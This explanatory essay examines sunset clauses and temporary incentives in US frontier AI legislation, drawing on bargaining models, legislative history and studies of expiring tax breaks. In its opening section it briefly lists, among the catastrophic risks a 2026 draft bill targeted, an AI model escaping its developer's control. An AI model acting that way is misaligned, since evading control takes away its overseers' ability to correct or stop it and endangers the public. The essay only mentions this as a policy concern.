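# Sunset clauses and temporary incentives in the governance of frontier AI

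## What are sunset clauses and temporary incentives, and what would count as durable influence?

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to tax cuts, licensing boards and police powers, and some lawmakers now propose them for artificial intelligence. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law on the most advanced AI systems, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the government and open their records to licensed outside auditors. It would also have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models. Nearly all of these provisions, and the federal office in charge of them, would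 have ended three years after enactment unless Congress voted to keep them. The main exception was a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

The draft did not become law. In July 2026, seven weeks after proposing a three-year limit on most of their scheme, its two sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. It apparently has no time limit, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no expiry date. Both choices are defensible, and which is better depends on whether a time limit gives a government lasting influence over AI developers or mainly creates a deadline for everyone to worry about and lobby over.

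### Frontier developers and the appeal of a time limit

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training means running large amounts of text, images and other data through a mathematical model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. The company then refines and tests the model, and sells access to it or uses it in-house. All this takes enormous computing power, so bills tend to define frontier developers by computing, revenue or spending. Obernolte and Trahan set their thresholds at models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue, and kept the heaviest duties for companies above $500 million. They wanted to prevent a model from causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for instance by helping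 someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

Thresholds like these can become outdated. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that better algorithms may let a company reach the same capabilities with less computing power, and so fall below the threshold. He adds that the model itself may one day be the wrong thing to regulate. Lawmakers who expect a rule to prove wrong, but can't predict how, have a reason to favor one that expires automatically.

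But the same worry also supports remedies other than sunset clauses. King would prefer to leave technical judgments to licensed outside experts, who can revise their methods without a vote in Congress. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argued similarly in a statement carried by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He was arguing for a market of independent verifiers and didn't mention expiry dates there. Uncertainty about the technology is a reason to make rules easy to change, but it isn't enough to show that they should expire.

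The sponsors also argued for ending the draft's preemption of state law after three years. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law; where it applies, a state cannot enforce its own rule, even a stricter one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft said the time limit would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law changed. Still, according to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption provision. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of how much state law it overrode. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and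 found that none of them preempted stronger state laws.

### Renewal, lapse and fallback

Before the date in a sunset clause, lawmakers can renew the measure by voting to continue it, with or without changes. If the date passes without renewal, the measure lapses. A lapse can be deliberate, as when a legislature considers the law and rejects it, or unintended, as when a legislature runs out of time to vote.

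The effect of a lapse depends on the fallback, the legal position that applies if an expiring measure is not renewed. Under the June draft, the fallback would have been state law rather than no regulation at all. California, New York and Illinois had passed their own frontier safety laws, and once federal preemption ended, states could presumably have enforced any such rules they had kept. A developer thinking about renewal would have had to compare one set of federal rules with several sets of state rules.

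The fallback also includes older executive powers. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US government issued an export control directive in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using two new models from the developer Anthropic. It did so without any statute written for frontier AI. Anthropic found the order so complex to apply that it suspended access for all customers.

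A temporary incentive is a subsidy, tax break, exemption or legal protection that a government grants for a fixed period. The June draft would have given auditors immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had examined, in a section that expired after three years. Preemption was an incentive for developers because it relieved them of some state rules. It would also have expired after three years, on the same day as their new federal duties.

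### Four devices with dates in them

AI bills contain many dates that have nothing to do with expiry. A simple way to sort a bill's dates is to ask what happens if the legislature does nothing.

A sunset clause ends a law, whereas a mandatory review without expiry only requires a report, and the law stays in force whatever the report finds. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the market for AI auditors and on their independence from the industry.

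People often treat expiry and review as the same thing because the classic sunset scheme combines them. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a Congressional Research Service paper, McMurtry (2002) describes the scheme's two usual components: a threat of termination that forces lawmakers to act, and a framework for evaluating past performance. The June draft included the threat but only part of the evaluation. The head of the federal AI centre would have reported to Congress each year, starting by January 2028, on safety incidents, outdated definitions and gaps in the centre's legal powers, but the draft's frontier provisions did not require anyone to judge whether they should be renewed.

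A delayed start date has the opposite effect from a sunset clause, because the duty takes effect if legislators do nothing. Large developers would have had one year from enactment to publish their risk plans and hire auditors. Because the three-year period also started at enactment, the central duties would have bound companies for about two years, enough for four or five of the twice-yearly audits. The "three years" in a summary of such a bill can therefore overstate how long its duties apply.

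Another temporary measure is the emergency order, which an official issues against a particular danger and which expires in days or weeks. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding, and Congress would not need to vote. If the Secretary does nothing, the restriction on that model ends, but the Secretary keeps the power to issue new orders.

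### How expiry dates spread

Temporary laws are much older than the phrase "sunset clause". From 1689, the English Parliament passed the Mutiny Act, the legal basis for army discipline, for about a year at a time, so the Crown had to keep asking Parliament to renew it. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, was set to expire in March 1801, and Congress let it. In both cases, legislators used the end date to keep control over a power that they or their opponents distrusted.

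The idea of setting deadlines for whole agencies came later. William O. Douglas proposed a ten-year life for regulatory agencies when he headed the Securities and Exchange Commission in the late 1930s. According to Illinois Issues' *Sunset Laws* (1977), he believed that an agency did its creative work in its first decade, if ever, and was then likely to become a captive of bureaucracy. President Roosevelt was reportedly amused but ignored the proposal.

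The political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the idea in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*, where he proposed a "tenure of statutes" act. He wanted better law rather than smaller government. He thought Congress kept passing vague statutes that left the real decisions to bargaining between agencies and organised interests. Under his proposal, an agency facing the end of its statute would have to revise and clarify it in light of ten years' use. Most people who borrowed the proposal misunderstood his reasons. In a later letter to the *Ripon Forum*, Lowi recalled that the reform group Common Cause had given his idea the catchier name "sunset", after which reformers concentrated on efficiency and short lives for agencies.

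Colorado passed the first state sunset law, which its governor signed on 22 April 1976. According to Woodard and Howe's *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (1989), the law put each regulatory agency on a staggered schedule of review and termination, and an agency ceased to exist unless the legislature passed a new law to renew it. The law aimed to remove restrictions and agencies that the public did not need for its protection. Other states quickly copied Colorado. McMurtry counts 36 states with some version of sunset by 1982, while Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) gives 35. By 1992 only 22 states still used the process, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reproduced on the reference site Akarinohon.

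These state laws differ from the June draft in scope and duration. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* distinguishes general sunset laws, which require regular review of many agencies or programmes, from specific clauses that end all or part of one statute. Congress has mostly used specific clauses, as Obernolte and Trahan did in the June draft. The abstract of *Sunset Legislation in the States* puts the typical state term at four to twelve years. The draft's term is three years, or two after subtracting the year of delay.

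An end date on a statute is weak evidence that anyone plans to reconsider it. In US federal tax law, end dates multiplied for reasons that had little to do with review. A Senate rule, the Byrd Rule, lets senators block parts of certain fast-track budget bills if those parts would add to the deficit beyond the years the budget covers. Akarinohon notes that the drafters of the large 2001 tax cuts complied by having the cuts expire at the start of 2011. Few supporters wanted the cuts to end, and Congress extended them before they expired, then made most of them permanent in January 2013. Smaller tax breaks known as tax extenders are also enacted with end dates and repeatedly renewed, often for a year or two and sometimes retroactively. The best-known example is the credit for research spending, which was temporary from 1981 until 2015.

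### When influence is durable

A temporary measure has durable influence over AI developers if it changes what they do for longer than its first term. This can happen either because lawmakers renew the measure at useful strength or because companies keep up the practice after the measure ends.

The words "useful strength" matter because a renewal can preserve a law's title and little else. If Congress had renewed the June draft's preemption clause but let the audits lapse, the law would have been renewed with less influence over developers than before. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) describes a related danger in the July bill, that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties but leave preemption in place permanently.

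The second route is harder to verify. If developers went on publishing risk plans after a federal duty lapsed, the reason might be the duty, a California requirement to publish the same plans, or customers' expectations. The measure's effect should be judged against what companies would have done had it never existed, taking the fallback into account. Subsidies can also cause a timing shift, in which companies move activity forward to meet a deadline and do correspondingly less afterwards. A developer that starts building a data centre in December instead of March, to catch an expiring tax break, has changed only the timing. A count that stops in December will miss the later fall and make the tax break look far more effective than it was.

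The optimistic hypothesis is that expiry dates produce durable influence by making lawmakers review what they passed. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the Archbridge Institute, calls a version of this the "Good Government Hypothesis", which holds that only agencies and rules that can show public value under scrutiny should survive. For AI, the hope would be that Congress uses incident reports and audits to review the law after three years, fixes outdated definitions and renews the rest. By then, developers would have trained staff and built procedures that cost less to keep than to dismantle.

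The sceptical hypothesis is that a short term mostly produces uncertainty and lobbying. Even the libertarian Cato Institute's greatest concern about the June draft was that most of the draft's governance structure would wind down in three years, subject to "volatile political winds". A company that expects a rule to vanish has less reason to build anything lasting around it. Lowi unintentionally gave another reason for doubt when he wrote in his letter that bargaining always favours rich, well-organised and highly specialised interests. Every renewal reopens the bargaining, and *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier of developers under the July bill at roughly five companies, a group unusually well placed to organise.

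The alternatives to an expiring statute include a permanent one and no statute at all, and an arrangement without a statute can be even more fragile than one that expires. *Congress moves at tech pace* cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 under an executive order to investigate major computer intrusions. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved the board in the middle of an investigation. It had lasted about three years, the same span that the June draft would have written into law.

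The content of renewals is better evidence than their number, since both hypotheses predict many renewals. Legislators may renew a good rule because it works, but they may also renew a bad tax break because its beneficiaries lobby effectively. Amendments that follow from a review, duties that keep their force, and company practices that continue where no other law requires them would all favour the hopeful view. Last-minute extensions of unchanged text, accidental lapses, lobbying that peaks before each deadline, and investment that jumps before the expiry date and slumps after it would count against it.

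## How does an expiry date change bargaining between lawmakers?

In 1789 the first US Congress debated whether its new law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an end date unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law, but Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the President or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an expiry date won, as the law professor Jacob Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007).

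An expiry date changes what happens if lawmakers can't agree, which Gerry had seen is the main way it affects bargaining. A federal law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the President, so any one of them can usually block a change. Supporters who control one of the three can usually keep a permanent law by refusing to repeal it, while opponents in the same position can end an expiring law by refusing to renew it. An expiry date can therefore shift the advantage from a law's supporters to its opponents, even if the rest of the text is identical.

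### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a study of local public spending, sets out the standard model of this kind of bargaining. A proposer, or "agenda setter", makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which they accept if they like it at least as much as the fallback. The proposer knows what the voters want, so it asks for the most that a majority will accept. A school board that wants a large budget does better if a "no" vote would close the schools than if it would leave last year's budget in place.

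The same reasoning applies to a rule on AI developers. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 10, and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. A committee chair whose ideal is 7 writes the bill, and the current rule is at 5. She needs the consent of one veto player, such as the President or the senator with the deciding vote.

If the current rule is permanent, the fallback is 5. A moderate veto player with an ideal of 3 will reject anything stricter than 5, and so will an opponent with an ideal of 1, so the rule stays at 5 in both cases.

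Now suppose the rule expires and the fallback is 0. The moderate is 3 points away from 0, so he will accept anything up to 6, which is also 3 points away from him. If the chair needs his vote, she proposes 6 and the rule tightens. The opponent is only 1 point away from 0 and will accept nothing above 2. If the chair needs the opponent's vote instead, she proposes 2, because she prefers that to no rule, and the rule weakens.

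The effect of an expiry date depends on whether the veto player prefers the current rule or a lapse. The moderate prefers the current rule, so the chair can use the threat of a lapse to get him to accept a higher one. She gains even though a lapse would leave her 7 points from her ideal and him only 3 points from his, so the advantage does not always go to whoever minds a lapse less. The opponent prefers a lapse, so he can use the same threat to pull the rule down. The dividing line is an ideal of 2.5, midway between a lapse at 0 and the current rule at 5.

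The size of the drop matters too. With the chair still writing the bill, the final strictness is:

| Veto player's ideal | Fallback of 5 (permanent rule) | Fallback of 2 (weaker rule) | Fallback of 0 (no rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The moderate ends up with a stricter rule when the fallback is 0 than when it is 2, because a fallback of 2 is close to what he wants and he would lose little under it. Romer and Rosenthal proved a general version of this for budgets. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget the proposer can win, and often increases it. If a federal AI rule gave way to state laws when it expired, the fallback would be somewhere above zero, so the rule's supporters could not count on the result in the last column.

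In the model, whoever writes the renewal bill also has a large advantage. If the moderate writes it and the chair has the veto, nothing changes under a permanent rule, because the chair refuses anything below 5. But when the rule is about to expire, the chair will accept any proposal over having no rule, so the moderate proposes 3 and gets it. When the chair drafts instead, the same two people with the same fallback produce a rule of 6. The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends on who chairs the committee when it expires, which lawmakers may not know when they add the clause.

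Romer and Rosenthal applied their model to the sunset bills of the time, including a 1976 Senate bill that would have made Congress review and reauthorise programmes at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it might increase waste in programmes that most legislators wanted to keep. An agency that controls the proposal can ask for more when the alternative is a budget of zero, especially if the reviewing committees have too much work to look closely. They thought a fallback budget above zero would better control spending on important programmes.

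Oregon later provided a test. Its school districts had to ask voters to approve their operating levies, and if voters refused, spending fell back to a level that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 the state instead used a "safety net" that set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending, which was close to replacing an expiring budget with a permanent one. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, finds that the change sharply limited school boards' power to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good evidence that fallbacks matter in practice, at least where one body controls the proposal. Congress, by contrast, has two houses and many committees, and a lawmaker who can block a bill and draft a rival one is in a stronger position than an Oregon voter.

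The proposer may also be able to make a series of offers, each tailored to whatever the earlier votes have left in place. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models this case and finds that she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, as when legislators divide money. Where it applies, an expiry date matters much less than control of the agenda.

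Romer and Rosenthal also assumed that the proposer knows exactly what others will accept. Without that assumption, expiry becomes riskier. Suppose the chair misjudges the moderate and asks for 7, and the moderate refuses. A permanent rule would stay at 5, but a rule about to expire would lapse if there were no time for another offer.

### Better information and rival forecasts

When a technology is new, lawmakers often don't know what they want, and Gersen's case for temporary laws rests largely on this uncertainty. He treats a temporary law as a decision in stages, in which lawmakers choose once with poor information and again a few years later with more. The benefit is largest where the first choice is most likely to be wrong. If the first choice was right, the expiry date only makes lawmakers pass the law twice and gives opponents an easy opportunity to end it.

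Gersen also expects temporary laws to limit the damage from panic. People tend to overestimate risks that are new or vivid, and legislators can rarely refuse to act after a disaster. An expiry date lets them act while postponing any long-term commitment. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), the main case against Gersen, Rebecca Kysar replied that people also underreact to new risks. They resist giving up benefits they already enjoy, and they give immediate costs more weight than later harms. So if the first law was too weak, its expiry will make matters worse.

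Gersen also argued that an expiry date gives lobbyists, who often know more than the legislators they talk to, a reason to be honest, because they will need votes again when the law expires. This would be valuable in AI policy, since developers know far more about their own models than Congress does. But Gersen's own case study gave the argument little support. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Industry witnesses told Congress that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was a risk that private insurers could not cover alone. Yet insurers had spent years asking for a similar backstop for natural disasters. Gersen called this "something of an embarrassment for one portion of the theory".

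Deciding in stages can also settle a dispute between people who want the same thing but make different forecasts. Suppose two legislators are considering a rule that will bring the public 1 point of benefit a year if it works and 1 point of harm a year if it doesn't. Three years of experience will show whether it works. The optimist puts the chance of success at 80 percent and the doubter at 40 percent.

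The doubter expects to lose 2 points over ten years under a permanent rule, so he votes no. If the rule instead expires after three years and is renewed only if it has worked, he expects to lose 0.6 points in the first three years and gain 2.8 over the next seven, so he votes yes. The optimist also prefers this version, because she expects 7.4 points from it and only 6 from the permanent rule. Both can vote for the same bill even though they still disagree about how likely the rule is to work.

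The compromise works only if Congress bases renewal on the evidence. If a successful rule has only a 70 percent chance of renewal because Congress may run out of time, the optimist expects about 5.7 points and would do better with a permanent rule. The sunset is better for her only if that chance is above 75 percent. If Congress renews the rule whether or not it works, the doubter again expects to lose 2 points and should have voted no.

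The comparison also assumes that Congress would never repeal a permanent rule that had failed. Kysar objects to this kind of assumption and calls laws without an end date "lasting" rather than "permanent" because Congress can always change them. Her example is a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008 after scientific opinion had changed. The example shows that repeal is possible, but this one took fifteen years, so someone who fears getting stuck with a bad rule would still have reason to worry.

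### When today's deal becomes tomorrow's fallback

A permanent law becomes the fallback in every later negotiation, and fear of this can stop legislators from reaching a deal at all. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models two players who repeatedly choose between two policies as conditions change. The policy in force continues until both agree to replace it. The players disagree more often than they would with a fixed fallback, and under some conditions they never agree to change anything. Even players with very similar preferences can reach this gridlock if they are patient enough.

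Suppose a legislator normally favours light regulation. After a serious AI incident, she thinks a strict rule would do 2 points of good this year but 1 point of harm in each later year, and she will need her rival's consent to loosen it. If she expects to wait for that consent through more than two of the later years, she will vote against the rule even though she wants it today. If the rule expires after one year, she can vote for it.

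A sunset clause that always returns the law to the same position therefore removes the source of the gridlock. This is probably the best theoretical argument for expiry dates, because it applies even when nobody learns anything new before the law expires.

But a fixed fallback causes problems of its own. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, studied two parties who bargain each period over spending on a public good. The parties value it differently, and their valuations may change. "Mandatory" spending continues until they agree to change it, as a permanent law does. "Discretionary" spending stops unless they reach a new agreement. Relying on only one type of spending is typically inefficient, meaning that another plan would help at least one party without hurting the other.

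The solution in the model is to make mandatory programmes more flexible. Bowen and colleagues name three ways to do this: letting the parties choose a mix of mandatory and discretionary spending, adding sunset provisions, and writing programmes that adjust automatically to circumstances. They describe these as suited to "increasingly complex environments", which seems to place sunset provisions in the middle of that range. If conditions could change in many ways, a rule that adjusts to them may do better than one that expires.

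These results are about what well-designed institutions could achieve. In both models the parties bargain in every period, whereas Congress may not return to a subject for years. The results support using expiry dates in some laws, but a legislator can't use them to determine whether three years is the right term for an AI rule.

### Is an expiring law easier to pass?

Supporters of sunset clauses often argue that a law with an end date is easier to pass. Gersen thinks that a temporary law "almost certainly" takes less political effort initially than a permanent one. Kysar, who dislikes temporary laws, grants that this is a reasonable assumption because expiry makes compromise easier, but neither of them measured the effect.

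Following Gersen, suppose a law gives its supporters a benefit of *v* each year, and they multiply the value of each further year by a discount factor *δ*. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) to them, or 10*v* if *δ* is 0.9. With the same discount factor, a three-year law with no prospect of renewal is worth only 2.71*v*. Opponents have correspondingly less to lose from the temporary law, so they should fight it less hard.

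However, the difference shrinks if people expect renewal. With an 80 percent chance of renewal every three years, the temporary law is worth about 6.5*v*, or almost two-thirds as much as the permanent one. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) treats sophisticated actors' expectations about renewal as no less important than renewal itself. Opponents who have watched Congress renew similar laws for decades have little reason to soften their opposition because a law is temporary.

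Lower stakes alone also can't turn a "no" into a "yes". If no rule exists yet, the opponent whose ideal is 1 will accept a strictness of 2 at most. If the chair offers him a rule of 5 that ends in three years, he is worse off in each of those years than he would be with no rule. The end date makes his loss smaller but doesn't remove it, so he needs another reason to agree. He might be unsure of his own forecast, like the doubter, or the chair might offer him something elsewhere in the bill. A short term makes such a trade easier, because a smaller concession will make up for a smaller loss.

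It is hard to tell from past cases whether an expiry date helps a bill pass. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within six weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and about half of its powers had an expiry date. The terrorism insurance law had a three-year term and still took about fifteen months to pass. The expiry dates may have helped the PATRIOT Act, but the sense of emergency seems a better explanation for its speed. Kysar thinks that making the repeal of the federal estate tax temporary helped win over the median legislator. She adds that Congress had other ways to compromise, such as a permanent cut that exempted more estates.

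The growing number of temporary tax laws does not settle whether expiry dates win votes, either. Kysar cites congressional lists that show 18 federal tax provisions expiring in 1990 and 69 in 2010. But budget rules made short terms look cheap during this period, so Congress had a reason to prefer them even if they won no extra votes. The claim that expiry dates win votes is most convincing where legislators disagree about how a rule will turn out, but it remains untested for expiring laws in general.

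### Renewal and the case for lasting laws

Supporters who avoid concessions by making a law temporary may have to make them later to get it renewed. A renewal bill must get through committee, both houses and the President again, whereas supporters of a lasting law can keep it by blocking repeal at any one of these points.

Gersen argues that temporary laws don't always take more effort overall than permanent ones. Supporters must defend a law against repeal as well as pass it. Few opponents will bother to attack a law in its second year if it ends in its third, so a short-lived law takes little effort to defend until the deadline. He concludes that the total effort could be greater or smaller for a temporary law, though he thinks a term as short as three years probably increases the effort spent on passing it.

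Renewals also take time away from other business. Gersen and Kysar both cite a 1992 study by the political scientist Christine DeGregorio, in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs. An aide on the House Interior Committee, which then faced the expiry of a nuclear power law, told her that "we are not the masters of our own fates". Gersen sees this as a transfer of control from future committee leaders to the legislators who set the date, while Kysar sees it as a burden on later majorities, who must spend time renewing old laws before they can pursue their own plans.

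Her more serious objection is that an expiry date can give power to a Congress that left office long ago, because the law that Congress passed returns when the temporary one lapses. She gives the example of a Congress that repeals the estate tax for 2010 only. Before the repeal, estates worth up to $1 million were exempt. Suppose that by the end of 2010 most members want to exempt estates worth up to $3.5 million. If procedural obstacles stop them from voting in time, the exemption returns to $1 million, even though most of them would rather have kept the repeal.

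Congress often gets around these obstacles by attaching an expiring measure to a must-pass bill, which legislators feel unable to reject. A veto player must then accept or reject the whole package. The opponent with an ideal of 1 would hold out for a weaker rule in a separate vote, but he may accept an unchanged 5 if refusing would also block disaster relief or the defence budget. Bundling protects the rule from an accidental lapse, but it also removes the pressure to reconsider it.

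A bill to renew an expiring law can itself become must-pass legislation. Kysar quotes a researcher at the Tax Policy Center who called the yearly need to extend tax breaks a "useful political vehicle" for pet projects. A bill to renew an AI law could attract unrelated provisions in the same way, and its supporters would have to decide which to tolerate.

For these reasons, and because she expects more lobbying at each renewal, Kysar recommends a presumption in favour of lasting laws. However, her *Dynamic Legislation* (2019) examines devices that can help Congress overcome gridlock, and includes sunsets among the laws that prompt it to act.

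Even in 2011 she was willing to relax her presumption for emergencies and experiments. In an emergency, legislators can tie the law's expiry to the end of the crisis, and the interest groups around it may then break up. The danger from frontier AI has no such end point, so a frontier AI rule would have to qualify as an experiment. That is a demanding standard for a law with a term as short as the June 2026 draft's, especially since Congress would have to draw conclusions from the experiment early enough to pass a renewal bill on time.

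## How do companies respond to an incentive that will expire?

A company whose tax credit ends in December can hurry to use it, wait to see whether lawmakers renew it, or change its business in a way that outlasts the credit. Hurrying moves investment earlier, while waiting delays it until lawmakers decide. Only a lasting change gives the government durable influence, and it usually happens because the company has built something too useful to abandon or has learned to do something more cheaply. Hurrying and lasting change both raise investment while the credit is available, so observers can't tell them apart until the deadline passes.

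### Hurrying and waiting

Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth 90 to the company that builds it. A credit of 20 would turn the loss of 10 into a gain of 10, but the company must commit to the project before it knows whether lawmakers will renew the credit. If the chance of renewal is *p*, the company's expected profit is 90 − 100 + 20*p*, so it invests only if *p* is greater than one half.

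Most companies can wait, though, which makes them much harder to persuade. Suppose a company can delay its decision by a year, and that the delay reduces the value of any gain by a tenth. By then it will know whether the credit has been renewed, and will build only if it has. Waiting is worth 9*p*, where *p* is the chance of renewal, and this is more than committing now is worth unless *p* is above about 91 percent. At 70 percent, the company expects to make 4 by committing now and 6.3 by waiting.

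A project worth 110 is profitable without the credit, so the company will build it anyway, and the credit can affect only when. Suppose the company plans to start next spring but could start in December, before the credit expires, at an extra cost of 4. Starting in December secures the credit of 20, while starting in spring secures it only if lawmakers renew it. The company will start in December if the chance of renewal is below 80 percent. Doubt about renewal can therefore speed up investment before a deadline and hold it back once the credit has lapsed.

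Even the good project may stall during a lapse. If lawmakers might bring the credit back only for projects that start after the vote, building now earns 10, while waiting a year is worth 9 + 18*p*. The company waits if it thinks the probability of renewal, *p*, is more than about 6 percent. *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (House and Shapiro, 2008) points out that Congress usually makes tax changes retroactive so that companies don't delay while it debates. But the government then also pays for projects that companies had already started without the credit.

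### Temporary depreciation rules

Some of the most careful studies of temporary incentives concern a US tax rule called bonus depreciation. Companies must usually deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income over several years, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct a large share immediately. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives the example of a company that spends $1 million on computers. A 50 percent bonus raises its first-year tax saving from $70,000 to $210,000, but the total saving over six years remains $350,000. The company gains only by getting the money sooner, which at a 7 percent discount rate is worth about $20,000, or 2 percent of the purchase price.

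Congress introduced a 30 percent bonus in 2002, raised it to 50 percent in 2003 and let it expire at the end of 2004. House and Shapiro used the fact that the rule covered only some assets. They forecast investment in each type of asset from data up to 2000, then compared the forecasts with what companies bought. Investment rose sharply in the assets that gained most from the bonus. They estimate that a subsidy worth 1 percent of an asset's price raised investment in it by roughly 6 to 14 percent.

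One explanation for the rush to buy before a subsidy expires is that a long-lived asset is worth almost the same whether a company buys it this year or next. If a telephone network will last for decades, even a small discount is a good reason to buy it before the discount ends. The yearly response to a temporary subsidy can therefore be much larger than the response to a permanent one of the same size. Anyone who uses the rush before a deadline to predict the effect of a permanent subsidy will greatly overestimate it.

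House and Shapiro's theory predicts that investment in long-lived assets will return to normal after 2004, without a clear slump. Companies do buy less later, but they spread the reduction over so many years that it is hard to see in any one of them. A missing slump is therefore weak evidence that an incentive created new investment. The data on this expiry are also unclear. In one version of the estimates the effect had almost gone by 2005, and in another it lasted through 2006. The deadline was less sharp than it looked, because some large projects could still claim the bonus until January 2006 and Congress had extended a similar tax break for small businesses.

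Zwick and Mahon had more detailed data, from the tax returns of more than 120,000 companies between 1993 and 2010. They compared industries that mostly buy long-lived equipment, which gain a lot from the bonus, with industries that mostly buy short-lived equipment. The bonus raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent on average between 2001 and 2004, and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, after Congress revived it. It had no detectable effect on structures, most of which didn't qualify. That makes it less likely that the favoured industries were doing well for other reasons.

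Zwick and Mahon looked for a shift in timing by testing whether a stronger incentive led to lower investment two years later. The estimated effect was negative but only about a fifth the size of the immediate effect, and it could easily have been due to chance. They conclude that companies moved little investment from one year to another. That may be right, but the margin of error also allows for a reversal of about half the immediate effect, and their data include only one expiry, the blurred one in 2004.

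They also found that small companies responded 95 percent more than big ones, and that companies responded only when the deduction cut their current tax bill. Companies without taxable profits could save the deduction for later years, but they behaved almost as if it were worthless. If this holds for AI, a temporary deduction would have little influence on a developer that is very large or has no taxable profits yet.

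### Old cars

In the summer of 2009 the US government paid car dealers $3,500 to $4,500 for each old, inefficient vehicle that a customer traded in for a more efficient new one. The programme, Cash for Clunkers, lasted a month and subsidised 677,842 purchases at a cost of $2.85 billion. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2010) compared sales across 957 US cities, using those with few qualifying old cars to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

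An early version of *The effects of fiscal stimulus* estimated that the programme caused about 360,000 extra purchases in July and August, which implies that almost half of the subsidised buyers would have bought a car in those two months anyway. Sales in the cities with many old cars then fell below those in the other cities, and by March 2010 the difference in total sales had almost disappeared. On that estimate, the government spent nearly $8,000 for each car that someone bought a few months early. The 2012 journal version puts the extra purchases at 370,000 and finds that lower sales over the next ten months offset most of them.

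This reversal does not necessarily mean the stimulus programme failed. President Obama's economic advisers had described its purpose as moving spending from the future to the present during a recession, but they expected the reversal to take five years and it took seven months. A government that wants to permanently change what companies do can't justify an incentive by saying that it moved spending forward.

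The length of the two programmes is a plausible reason why car sales reversed so quickly when equipment purchases apparently did not, though the studies don't establish this. A household can replace its car in August instead of December, but a company can't plan and build a new production line in a month. Bonus depreciation lasted for about three years, long enough for companies to start projects that they would otherwise have rejected.

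### When uncertainty speeds investment up

Policymakers often assume that uncertain tax policy deters investment, and in some models it does. Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models companies that expect a single change in tax policy but don't know what it will be. They stop investing until they find out, then carry out the postponed projects all at once, producing a temporary boom.

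*Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf, 1999) models a company that can choose when to make an investment it can't undo, while its tax treatment changes at random. If tax policy drifts in many small steps, more uncertainty makes the company wait longer, as the usual argument predicts. But the US investment tax credit had changed abruptly, as Congress introduced it, removed it and brought it back. When the credit in the model jumps between a high and a low level in this way, more uncertainty makes the company invest sooner, because a company that has the high credit today can't expect a much better one and may soon lose the one it has.

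Both results come from models, not from observing companies, and they don't really conflict. In Stokey's model, companies face a decision that lawmakers have yet to make, while in Hassett and Metcalf's, they often already have a good tax credit available. *The Impact of Tax Uncertainty on Irreversible Investment* (2007) models tax uncertainty and also finds that it can either delay investment or bring it forward. Expiry dates can deter investment by creating uncertainty, but they can also cause companies to invest too early. A rush to invest isn't evidence that a policy is working well, because some of the projects would have been better if their builders had taken more time.

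### The wind credit

The US tax credit for wind power shows both reactions in the same industry. Congress created the credit in 1992. It paid 1.5 cents, adjusted for inflation, for each kilowatt-hour that a new wind farm generated in its first ten years. Until 2013, a wind farm had to be running by the deadline to qualify. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), Congress let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004 and renewed it retroactively some months later each time. Developers rushed to finish projects before each deadline, and construction fell steeply the following year.

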